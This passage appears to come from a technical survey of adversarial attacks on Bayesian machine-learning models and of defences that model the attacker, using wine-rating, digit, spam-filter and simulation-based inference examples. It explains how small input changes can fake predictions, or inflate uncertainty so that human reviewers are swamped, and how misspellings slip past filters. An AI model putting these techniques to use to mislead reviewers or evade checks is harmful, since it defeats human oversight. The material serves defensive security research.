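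A subtler attacker would choose a believable target. Arce and colleagues describe a winery that reports slightly false chemical measurements to a rating agency, which predicts quality with a small Bayesian neural network. A change of length 0.5 in the measurements raised the wine's expected profit from about 1.4 to the winery's target of 3. In another attack, a change of length 0.7 raised the predicted probability that the wine's quality exceeds 7.5 from nearly zero to more than 90%. The agency computed its posterior with Markov chain Monte Carlo, so a crude approximation does not explain these results.

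Keeping the model secret helped little. A winery that did not know the network's architecture did almost as well as one that knew everything. At a change of length 0.5, the remaining error was 0.73 for a winery with only a third of the training data, 0.43 for one that knew only the seven most predictive of the eleven measurements, and 1.36 for one that knew only the seven least predictive. An agency with limited resources could therefore start by verifying the most predictive measurements itself.

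### Attacks on uncertainty

Many systems use uncertainty to decide which predictions a person should check. An attacker can make a wrong prediction look certain, so that nobody checks it, or make sound predictions look doubtful. Suppose an insurer reviews any claim whose predicted label is too uncertain, normally 2% of claims. An attacker who raises the uncertainty of a tenth of the honest claims increases the reviewers' workload almost sixfold. If the reviewers can handle only the usual number, most of the doubtful claims go unchecked, possibly including fraudulent ones.

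How easily an attacker can create doubt depends on the model. In a linear regression with two standardised inputs, standard normal priors and a noise variance of 1, the predictive variance at input $x$ is roughly

$$1 + \frac{\|x\|^2}{n+1}$$

With ten training records, the attacker has to move an input about 3.3 units from the centre of the data to raise the predictive variance to twice the noise variance. With 700 records, the distance is 26 units, which a range check would detect. The attacker cannot reduce the predictive variance below 1, because changing the inputs does not affect the noise.

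A neural network classifier has no such floor. Arce and colleagues trained a small Bayesian neural network on MNIST digits and used the entropy of its predictions to separate digits from images of letters. Without an attack, digits had low entropy and letters had high entropy. Changes of Euclidean length 0.5 raised the entropy of the digits so much that it was almost useless for telling the two apart. Making letters look like confidently recognised digits was harder, but changes of the same length still removed most of the difference in entropy. These changes were small compared with those allowed in the attacks of Feng and colleagues, where changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 gives a length of 8.4.

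Carreau and colleagues showed that deleting or copying training records can also raise or lower uncertainty. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) tests defences that model the attacker, including against attacks on entropy.

### When a neural network computes the posterior

Some scientific models can simulate data but have no usable formula for the likelihood. In neural posterior estimation, the analyst draws many parameter values $\theta_i$ from the prior, simulates data $x_i$ from each, and trains a network $q$ to minimise

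$$-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log q(\theta_i \mid x_i)$$

In amortised inference, a neural network learns to turn any data set directly into an approximate posterior. The method is called amortised because the computation used in training is spread over all later uses. An attacker who alters the observed data poisons the posterior, but the attack works like evasion because the data are the input to a network the analyst has already trained.

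An exact posterior usually changes little when the data change little. Adding 0.05 degrees to each of the twenty cold-store readings moves the posterior mean by 0.05 degrees, a Kullback-Leibler divergence of only 0.025, and no other change of the same total length does more. Gloeckler, Deistler and Macke (2023), in *Adversarial robustness of amortized Bayesian inference*, looked for the small change $\delta$ that moves the network's answer furthest:

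$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\; d_{KL}\big(q(\cdot \mid x),\, q(\cdot \mid x+\delta)\big)$$

The attack targeted networks trained on 100,000 simulations for each of several tasks, using 10,000 test data sets per task. It moved the estimated posterior several orders of magnitude further than random noise of the same size, except in a linear model with normal noise. The estimated posteriors became concentrated on the wrong parameter values.

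Data simulated from the attacked posterior resembled neither the clean nor the altered observations. A correct posterior for the altered observations would have reproduced them, so the attack had made the network's estimate wrong without a matching change in the true posterior. Gloeckler and colleagues used Markov chain Monte Carlo to confirm, on some of the tasks, that the estimates approximated the true posterior poorly. Networks trained on the same simulator also had different weak points, which suggests that the fault lies mainly in the network. In one epidemic model, however, the altered data showed infections rising again after almost dying out, which the simulator could not produce.

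Before using the estimated posterior, an analyst can therefore compare the data with simulations from it. Gloeckler and colleagues did not test an attacker who also tries to pass this check.

Their defence makes the network less sensitive to its input during training. For a small change,

$$d_{KL}\big(q(\cdot \mid x),\, q(\cdot \mid x+\delta)\big)\approx\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}\mathcal{I}_x\,\delta,\qquad \mathcal{I}_x=\mathbb{E}_q\big[\nabla_x\log q(\theta \mid x)\,\nabla_x\log q(\theta \mid x)^{\top}\big]$$

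The matrix $\mathcal{I}_x$ is the Fisher information of the estimated posterior with respect to the data. Its largest eigenvalue measures the effect of the worst small change to the data, but it is slow to compute. Gloeckler and colleagues instead add a multiple of the trace to the training loss. The trace is never smaller than the largest eigenvalue, and a few posterior draws are enough to estimate it. A running average over training steps further reduces the number of draws needed.

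The penalty makes networks less accurate on clean data. In the cold store, the exact posterior has a trace of about 1, and a network can reduce the trace only by responding less to the readings or by reporting a wider posterior. In the experiments, the loss of accuracy on clean data was small for moderate penalties. The defended networks were usually underconfident, but their intervals often still contained the true parameters under fairly strong attacks. Training took four times as long as without the defence, but was up to ten times faster than with methods that generate attacks during training. Averaging several networks or adding random noise to the training data barely helped.

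The method also worked on a simulator of three nerve cells in a crab's stomach, with 31 unknown parameters and 750,000 usable simulations. Without the penalty, a small change to the voltage recordings produced an overconfident posterior whose simulations no longer matched the data. With the penalty, the posteriors for clean and altered recordings were similar, and simulations from both matched the recordings.

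### Later methods for amortised inference

The penalty has no formal guarantee. Bharti, Dellaporta and colleagues (2026), in *Amortised and provably-robust simulation-based inference*, provide one for a related approach, in which a network learns the likelihood and the analyst then updates the prior with it. They first prove that the ordinary version has an unbounded posterior influence function, so a single outlier can do unlimited damage. They then replace the log-likelihood with a loss based on its slope with respect to the data, $s_\theta(x) = \frac{d}{dx}\log q(x \mid \theta)$. For one-dimensional data the loss is

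$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[w(x_i)^2\,s_\theta(x_i)^2 + 2\,\frac{d}{dx}\big(w(x)^2\,s_\theta(x)\big)\Big|_{x=x_i}\right]$$

The weight $w$ given to a reading shrinks as its distance $d$ from a robust estimate of the centre grows. For a common type of network, the proof covers $w = 1/(1+d^2)$ but not $w = 1/\sqrt{1+d^2}$, which shrinks more slowly and was the usual choice in earlier work. A version with a restricted network and a normal prior gives the posterior as a formula, without sampling.

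This weighting bounds the harm from extreme values but does not address the attack of Gloeckler and colleagues. A reading 100 standard deviations from the centre has a squared weight of about $10^{-8}$, while a reading the attacker has moved by 0.05 keeps almost all its weight.

*Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation* (Khoo, Prangle and colleagues, 2026) corrects the input to a trained network without changing the network. Many such networks receive a few summary statistics instead of the full data. The method looks for the summary whose expected data lie closest to the observed data in maximum mean discrepancy, and gives that summary to the network. The paper's theorem covers the case where the share of outliers is vanishingly small. In tests with 100 observations, up to half of them false, the method generally reduced the error, but its performance could degrade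 when the false share was large.

The correction runs only if a preliminary check finds a mismatch between model and data. Khoo and colleagues found that the check sometimes missed moderate outliers, so the error was larger with these than with more extreme ones. An attacker who knew about the check could deliberately introduce moderate outliers.

In *Conservative neural posterior estimation via distributionally robust training*, Laplante, Hikida and colleagues (2026) train the network to minimise the worst average loss over all distributions within a chosen Wasserstein distance of the simulations. This improved the intervals' coverage when simulations were scarce. The training is meant to prevent overconfidence. It resembles a defence against small shifts to every reading, but that does not show that the network would resist a deliberate attack.

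Foundation models for tables, such as TabPFN, similarly amortise prediction. They take a whole training table as input and predict the labels of new rows without further fitting. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, 2025) found that small changes to the new rows markedly reduced accuracy on financial, medical and cybersecurity data, even with the training table intact. Gradually replacing rows of that table with adversarial examples improved robustness without retraining the network.

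*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports a less alarming result for attacks on the training table. It compared TabPFN with XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees, on 49 classification data sets. Under the poisoning attack on which the two differed most, TabPFN's average score fell from 0.854 to 0.828 and XGBoost's from 0.828 to 0.782.

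## Building the attacker into the model

An analyst who expects altered inputs can treat the attacker's behaviour as another uncertain quantity. When an input arrives, the analyst uses Bayes' rule to compare the probability that it is genuine with the probability that an attacker has disguised it. The hypothesis test for the cold store did this by assigning a 30% probability that someone had raised the readings. Spam filtering is a convenient example of applying this approach to prediction, because the spammer's aim is clear and the possible changes are easy to list.

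### A filter with two words

Suppose a filter checks each message for the words "prize" and "meeting", and half of all messages are spam. "Prize" appears in 60% of spam and 5% of legitimate mail, while "meeting" appears in 2% of spam and 50% of legitimate mail. The filter is a naive Bayes classifier, so it multiplies the probabilities for the two words. A message with "prize" but not "meeting" has probability 0.6 × 0.98 = 0.588 among spam and 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 among legitimate mail, so the probability that it is spam is 0.588/(0.588 + 0.025), or 96%. If the spammer adds "meeting", the two probabilities become 0.012 and 0.025. The probability of spam falls to 32%, and a filter that blocks anything above 50% lets the message through.

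Now suppose the analyst thinks that a spammer whose message contains only "prize" will add "meeting" half the time. Spam can then contain both words either from the start or because the spammer added "meeting", with total probability 0.012 + 0.5 × 0.588 = 0.306. The probability that a message with both words is spam rises to 0.306/0.331, or 92%, so the filter blocks it. The filter also still blocks messages with only "prize", which now have a 92% probability of being spam.

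Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial classification*, give the general rule. If $x'$ is the message that arrives, its probability among spam is

$$p(x' \mid \text{spam}) = \sum_{x} p(x \to x' \mid x, \text{spam})\;p(x \mid \text{spam})$$

where the sum covers every clean message $x$ that the spammer could have turned into $x'$. The probability among legitimate mail stays the same, since honest senders have no reason to disguise their messages. The analyst still trains the filter on clean mail and changes only how it interprets new messages.

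### Forecasting the attack

In adversarial risk analysis, the analyst derives the forecast by looking at the problem from the attacker's side. For each possible change $a$, including no change, let $p_a$ be the attacker's belief that the filter will catch the resulting message. The attacker chooses the change that maximises

$$p_a\,u_{\text{caught}}(a) + (1-p_a)\,u_{\text{through}}(a)$$

where the two utilities include the cost of making the change. The analyst doesn't know these beliefs and utilities, so draws them repeatedly from probability distributions, as González-Ortega and colleagues did for hypothesis tests. The share of draws in which the attacker turns $x$ into $x'$ is the forecast $p(x \to x' \mid x, \text{spam})$.

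For example, a delivered message might be worth 1 cent to the spammer. Adding "meeting" makes it less persuasive, which the analyst thinks costs the spammer between 0 and 1 cent. The analyst also thinks the spammer expects the word to raise the chance of delivery by 20 to 80 percentage points, an expected gain of 0.2 to 0.8 cents. If all values in each range are equally likely, the gain exceeds the cost in half the draws, which gives the 50% forecast.

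The attacker's beliefs are the hardest part to model because they depend on what the attacker thinks the analyst will do, which depends on what the attacker thinks the analyst expects, and so on. Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues suggest modelling only as many levels of this reasoning as the available information supports, and using a vague distribution at the last level. In their experiments, they centred the distribution of $p_a$ on the analyst's own probability that the message is spam, with an adjustable spread.

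An attacker can reason in the same way about the analyst. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* describes an attacker who averages over several candidate versions of the analyst's model and updates the weight of each candidate after seeing the real model's outputs.

### Equilibrium and worst-case training

Game-theoretic methods look for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side gains by changing only its own. They assume common knowledge, meaning that the two sides know each other's aims and beliefs. Rios Insua and colleagues consider this assumption unrealistic in security.

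In the two-word example, suppose both sides know that adding "meeting" costs the spammer half the value of a delivered message. In equilibrium, the spammer adds the word to only 2.2% of messages that contain just "prize". A message with both words is then equally likely to be spam or legitimate, and the filter lets half of such messages through at random. If real spammers instead add the word half the time, 92% of messages with both words are spam, but the same filter still lets half of them through.

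The first study of adversarial classification, by Dalvi and colleagues in 2004, avoided computing the full equilibrium. The analyst builds a filter for mail the attacker has not altered, the attacker finds the best attack on it, and the analyst then finds the best reply to that attack. Under common knowledge, the analyst gives each possible change a probability of 0 or 1. If the analyst is certain that every spammer adds "meeting", a message with only "prize" cannot be spam, so the filter lets it through and the spammer's best reply is to stop adding "meeting".

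Worst-case training, usually called adversarial training, needs no forecast of the attacker's aims. The analyst chooses the parameters that minimise the loss after the most damaging change to each training input, within a fixed limit:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|z-x_i\|\le\epsilon} L(z, y_i;\theta)$$

This prepares the model for one kind of attacker, who always makes the most harmful change the limit allows. It does not represent uncertainty about the attacker's method.

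### From two words to fifty-four

Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues tested adversarial risk analysis on 4,601 emails, 1,813 of them spam, each represented by the presence or absence of 54 words. The simulated spammer could add at most one word to each message and knew how likely the filter was to catch each version. The filter that modelled the spammer kept its accuracy above 90%, whereas Rios Insua and colleagues found that the ordinary filter was 76% accurate under attack.

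The new filter was more accurate on attacked mail than the ordinary filter was on clean mail, mainly because it blocked fewer legitimate messages. The simulated spammer lost little by adding a word, so the analyst expected almost all spam to arrive altered. A legitimate message that resembled unaltered spam therefore looked less suspicious. In the two-word example, if the analyst expects 97% of spammers to add "meeting", a message with only "prize" has just a 41% probability of being spam. However, a spammer who learned of this could get past the filter by sending unaltered spam.

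The sum over possible originals can be very long. With 54 words and no limit on the changes, any of $2^{54}$ messages, or about $2 \times 10^{16}$, could be the original. If the spammer can add at most one word, a message containing ten of the listed words has 11 possible originals, and if the spammer can add up to two, it has 56. Each original needs its own simulation of the attacker. To save time, the analyst can sample the originals and stop once the evidence for blocking is clear.

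In *Protecting Classifiers from Attacks* (2024), Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues extend the approach to other classifiers. The method they use during operation needs a sample of clean inputs that could have led to the observed one. They obtain this sample by approximate Bayesian computation, which simulates data and keeps the cases that resemble the observation.

For the two-word filter, the analyst could simulate 10,000 clean messages, half of them spam, and a spammer's response to each spam message. About 125 legitimate messages and 60 spam messages contain both words from the start, and attacks add "meeting" to another 1,470 spam messages. Of the 1,655 messages that end up with both words, 1,530 are spam, which again gives 92%. With many words or pixels, close matches become rare and the method takes too long, so Gallego and colleagues also propose a version for large problems that does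 its computation during training.

### Inferring the clean input

In *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua extend the approach from classification to any Bayesian prediction. They describe the attacker by an adversarial channel $p(x' \mid x, \theta)$, a probability distribution over the altered inputs $x'$ that the attacker might produce from a clean input $x$. The channel can depend on the model's parameters $\theta$ because an attacker may know the model.

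A channel can be as simple as random noise. The analyst can also randomise the settings or output of a known attack, mix several such attacks, or train a second neural network to produce harmful changes. The analyst can use the channel during training or when a new input arrives.

The reactive defence trains the model as usual and applies the channel to each new input. It assumes that the outcome $y$ depends on the clean input, which the analyst has to infer:

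$$p(y \mid x', \mathcal D) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta \mid \mathcal D}\left[\int p(y \mid x, \theta)\,p(x \mid x', \theta)\,dx\right], \qquad p(x \mid x', \theta) \propto p(x' \mid x, \theta)\,p(x)$$

Here $\mathcal D$ is the training data and $p(x)$ is the distribution of clean inputs. Suppose clean inputs are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the analyst expects the attacker to inflate each input by 20% and add noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. If a value of 3 arrives, the clean input has a posterior mean of 2.13 and a standard deviation of 0.38. With a known slope of 1 between input and outcome, the analyst forecasts an outcome of 2.13 instead of 3.

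For images, writing down $p(x)$ is difficult. Arce and colleagues use the training inputs themselves as the candidates for the clean input. With $S$ posterior draws $\theta_s$ and $N$ training inputs $x_i$, the forecast is

$$\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_{si}\,p(y \mid x_i,\theta_s), \qquad w_{si} = \frac{p(x' \mid x_i,\theta_s)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}p(x' \mid x_k,\theta_s)}$$

A training input gets a large weight if the channel could easily have turned it into the observed input. This offline version weights all posterior draws equally. An online version also gives more weight to the draws under which the observed input is most probable, so it updates beliefs about the model as well as the input.

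### Training on altered inputs

The proactive defence uses the channel during training. It supposes that the model saw an altered version of each training input, and averages the probability of the label over all the versions the attacker might have produced:

$$p(\theta \mid \mathcal D) \propto p(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{N}\int p(y_i \mid x',\theta)\,p(x' \mid x_i,\theta)\,dx'$$

Afterwards, the analyst makes predictions as usual. The defence needs no stored training data at that point and no model of clean inputs.

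This posterior has no simple formula, so Arce and colleagues use a variational approximation. To make the calculation manageable, they replace the logarithm of each average with the average of the logarithms, which is never larger. If two attacks are equally likely, and the correct label has a probability of 0.9 under one and 0.1 under the other, the logarithm of the average is −0.69 and the average of the logarithms is −1.20. The substitute therefore penalises the model more heavily for each attack that succeeds. In practice, the analyst repeatedly draws an altered version of each training input and fits the model to it.

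The two defences generally give different forecasts. In the one-input example, with plenty of training data and an outcome noise variance of 1, the proactive defence learns a slope of about 0.81. For an observed value of 3, it forecasts 2.44, while the reactive defence forecasts 2.13. Arce and colleagues prove that in this kind of model the forecasts can agree for every input only if the analyst can recover the clean input exactly.

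### Special cases, and an inconsistent sampler

Adversarial training is a limiting case of the proactive defence. If the channel puts all its probability on the most harmful change allowed, the integral reduces to a single term. If the analyst also uses a flat prior and keeps only the most probable parameter value, the result is the min-max problem above.

Randomised smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a majority vote, is a limiting case of the reactive defence. It assumes a channel of normal noise, a single parameter value and a flat prior over clean inputs. The flat prior centres the inferred clean input on the observed one. If the attacker in the one-input example only adds noise, randomised smoothing averages the model's predictions over inputs centred on 3. An analyst who knows that clean inputs have a variance of 1 would centre them on 2.4.

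A 2018 method by Ye and Zhu, called Bayesian Adversarial Learning, also aimed to compute a robust posterior. It alternates between drawing parameters given an altered data set $\tilde{\mathcal D}$ and drawing an altered data set given the parameters:

$$p(\theta \mid \tilde{\mathcal D}) \propto e^{-L(\tilde{\mathcal D};\theta)}\,p(\theta), \qquad p(\tilde{\mathcal D} \mid \theta,\mathcal D) \propto e^{L(\tilde{\mathcal D};\theta)-\alpha\,c(\tilde{\mathcal D},\mathcal D)}$$

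where $L$ is the loss, $c$ is the cost of the alterations and $\alpha$ sets the cost's weight. Alternating draws of this kind normally produce a sample from a joint distribution. Arce and colleagues prove that no joint distribution has both of these conditional distributions, because the loss enters them with opposite signs.

The conflict appears even with two data sets and two parameter values, where the loss is 0 when a parameter value is paired with its own data set and 1 otherwise. In any joint distribution, switching data sets must change the odds between the parameter values by the same factor as switching parameter values changes the odds between the data sets. Here the two factors are $e^2$ (about 7.4) and $e^{-2}$ (about 0.14), so the method's output is not a posterior for any model, though the method may still work in practice.

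### Experiments on digits, wine and house prices

Arce and colleagues tested the defences on MNIST digits with a small Bayesian neural network. The attacks could change an image by a Euclidean distance of up to 2, compared with up to 8.4 in the attacks of Feng and colleagues.

The table gives accuracy on clean images, under 50-step projected gradient descent, and under an attack designed only to raise the network's uncertainty. It also gives the log loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct digit. Always assigning 10% to each of the ten digits would give a log loss of 2.3.

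| Defence | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, gradient attack | Accuracy, uncertainty attack | Log loss, clean | Log loss, gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 6% | 89% | 0.1 | 16.3 |
| Adversarial training | 87% | 14% | 79% | 2.8 | 14.9 |
| Proactive, one-step attack plus noise | 96% | 67% | 93% | 0.4 | 3.6 |
| Proactive, mixture of attacks | 97% | 70% | 94% | 0.2 | 2.9 |
| Proactive, learned attacker | 96% | 60% | 93% | 0.4 | 4.6 |
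| Reactive, offline | 87% | 77% | 86% | 10.2 | 10.7 |
| Reactive, online | 89% | 81% | 88% | 3.5 | 4.1 |

The two reactive defences kept the highest accuracy under the gradient attack, but their probabilities were poor. Even on clean images, both had a log loss worse than 2.3, which is the log loss from giving every digit a probability of 10%. To save memory, they compared each input with only 100 training images, so the candidates did not include the true original. The mixture defence had good probabilities on clean images, but under the gradient attack its log loss was also worse than 2.3. It classified 70% of the attacked images correctly but was far too confident about many of the others.

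The adversarial training in this comparison was a weak version because it used one-step attacks. The standard method, as Rios Insua and colleagues explain, uses projected gradient descent to search for the worst change. The fairest comparison is with the proactive defence that used the same one-step attack but added random noise to its output. That defence was 67% accurate under the gradient attack, compared with 14% without the noise.

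Every proactive defence in the table was trained on roughly equal numbers of clean and altered images. When Arce and colleagues trained only on images from the learned attacker, accuracy on clean digits fell to 59%.

For wine quality, the gradient attack raised the root mean squared error of the undefended network from 0.75 to 15.2. The error under attack was 1.1 with the mixture defence and 0.9 with the learned attacker. For building energy, the attack raised the undefended network's error from 2.3 to 8.6, and the error under attack was 2.9 with the mixture defence.

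The mixture defence did worse on California house prices. Under the gradient attack, its error was 0.52, compared with 0.43 for the undefended network. But it reduced the error from 0.76 to 0.63 under a combined attack on accuracy and uncertainty.

The two approaches also differ in computing time. On a graphics processor, the online reactive defence took 2.5 seconds per digit, compared with 1.6 milliseconds for an ordinary prediction. For the wine data, which has far fewer inputs, it took 3.4 milliseconds instead of 0.6. The proactive defence roughly doubled the training time per batch for digits and added nothing to the prediction time. An analyst who has to classify images quickly will therefore need the proactive defence, while either is feasible for data with few inputs.

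### When the model of the attacker is wrong

The main objection to these methods is that they give false confidence when the forecast of the attacker's behaviour is wrong. Instead of adding words, a spammer can misspell suspicious ones or replace them with synonyms, two attacks listed in *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021). If the spammer writes "pr1ze", the two-word filter finds neither of its words in the message. It then calculates a 45% probability of spam and lets the message through, however carefully the analyst modelled added words.

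Assigning probabilities to several kinds of attack protects the analyst even when the individual forecasts are uncertain. An analyst who is sure that spammers never add "meeting" lets altered spam through, and one who is sure that they always add it lets unaltered spam through. An analyst who gives each possibility 50% blocks both kinds of spam, but with more false alarms. The filter now blocks all legitimate mail that contains "prize" (5% of the total), instead of only the mail that contains "prize" without "meeting" (2.5%).

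Modeling the attacker can make a filter block too much legitimate mail. Suppose the analyst expects a quarter of the spammers with a "prize" message to add "meeting" and another quarter to misspell "prize". A message with neither word then has a 53% probability of being spam. The filter would block all such messages, including 47.5% of legitimate mail. Even if the analyst's forecast is right, two words are not enough to separate disguised spam from ordinary mail, so the analyst needs more evidence about each message.

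The experiments give some support for hedging. Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues tested spammers whose beliefs about the filter differed from those the analyst expected. Accuracy stayed above 89% when these beliefs varied according to the type of distribution the analyst had assumed, and above 87% when they did not. A filter based on common knowledge did about as well when the spammer behaved almost as expected, but worse when the differences were large. Allowing for too much uncertainty lowered accuracy against a predictable spammer. The spammer added at most one word in every test, so the tests did not cover a new type of attack.

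In the digit experiments, the mixture defence was trained on random noise and one-step attacks of length 1, and kept 70% accuracy against a 50-step attack of length 2. The defence with a learned attacker kept 60% without the analyst specifying any attack in advance. However, all the test attacks followed the model's gradients and stayed within a limit on total length. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the defences would perform against an attacker who rotates a digit or covers part of it, and the house-price result shows that a defence can fail even against attacks of the kind tested.

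An analyst can check a proposed channel by leaving one kind of attack out of training and then testing the model on that attack. If accuracy drops sharply, the defence depends on guessing the attack correctly.

### From evasion to poisoning

These defences address evasion and assume that the training data are clean. In November 2026, Naveiro and colleagues, who reversed the radon decision by deleting seven homes from the data, still described the extension to poisoning as future work. They suggest using attacks like their own to model the opponent.

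The calculation would be much larger because the unknown clean input would be the whole data set. If the attacker had deleted records, the analyst would also have to average over the values those records might have had.

The cold store also shows that a decision can depend on a forecast of the attack that the data cannot check. Suppose the twenty readings average 5.4 degrees, and the analyst forecasts a 30% probability that someone has raised that average by 0.4, whatever the true temperature. Under the wide prior, true values of 5.0 and 5.4 are almost equally plausible, so the readings leave the 30% almost unchanged. The posterior puts 70% of its weight around 5.4 and 30% around 5.0, with a mean of 5.28, so the analyst switches the cooling on. If the forecast were above 50%, the mean would fall below 5.20 and the cooling would stay off. More readings with the same average would narrow both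 parts of the posterior but would not help the analyst determine which forecast was right.
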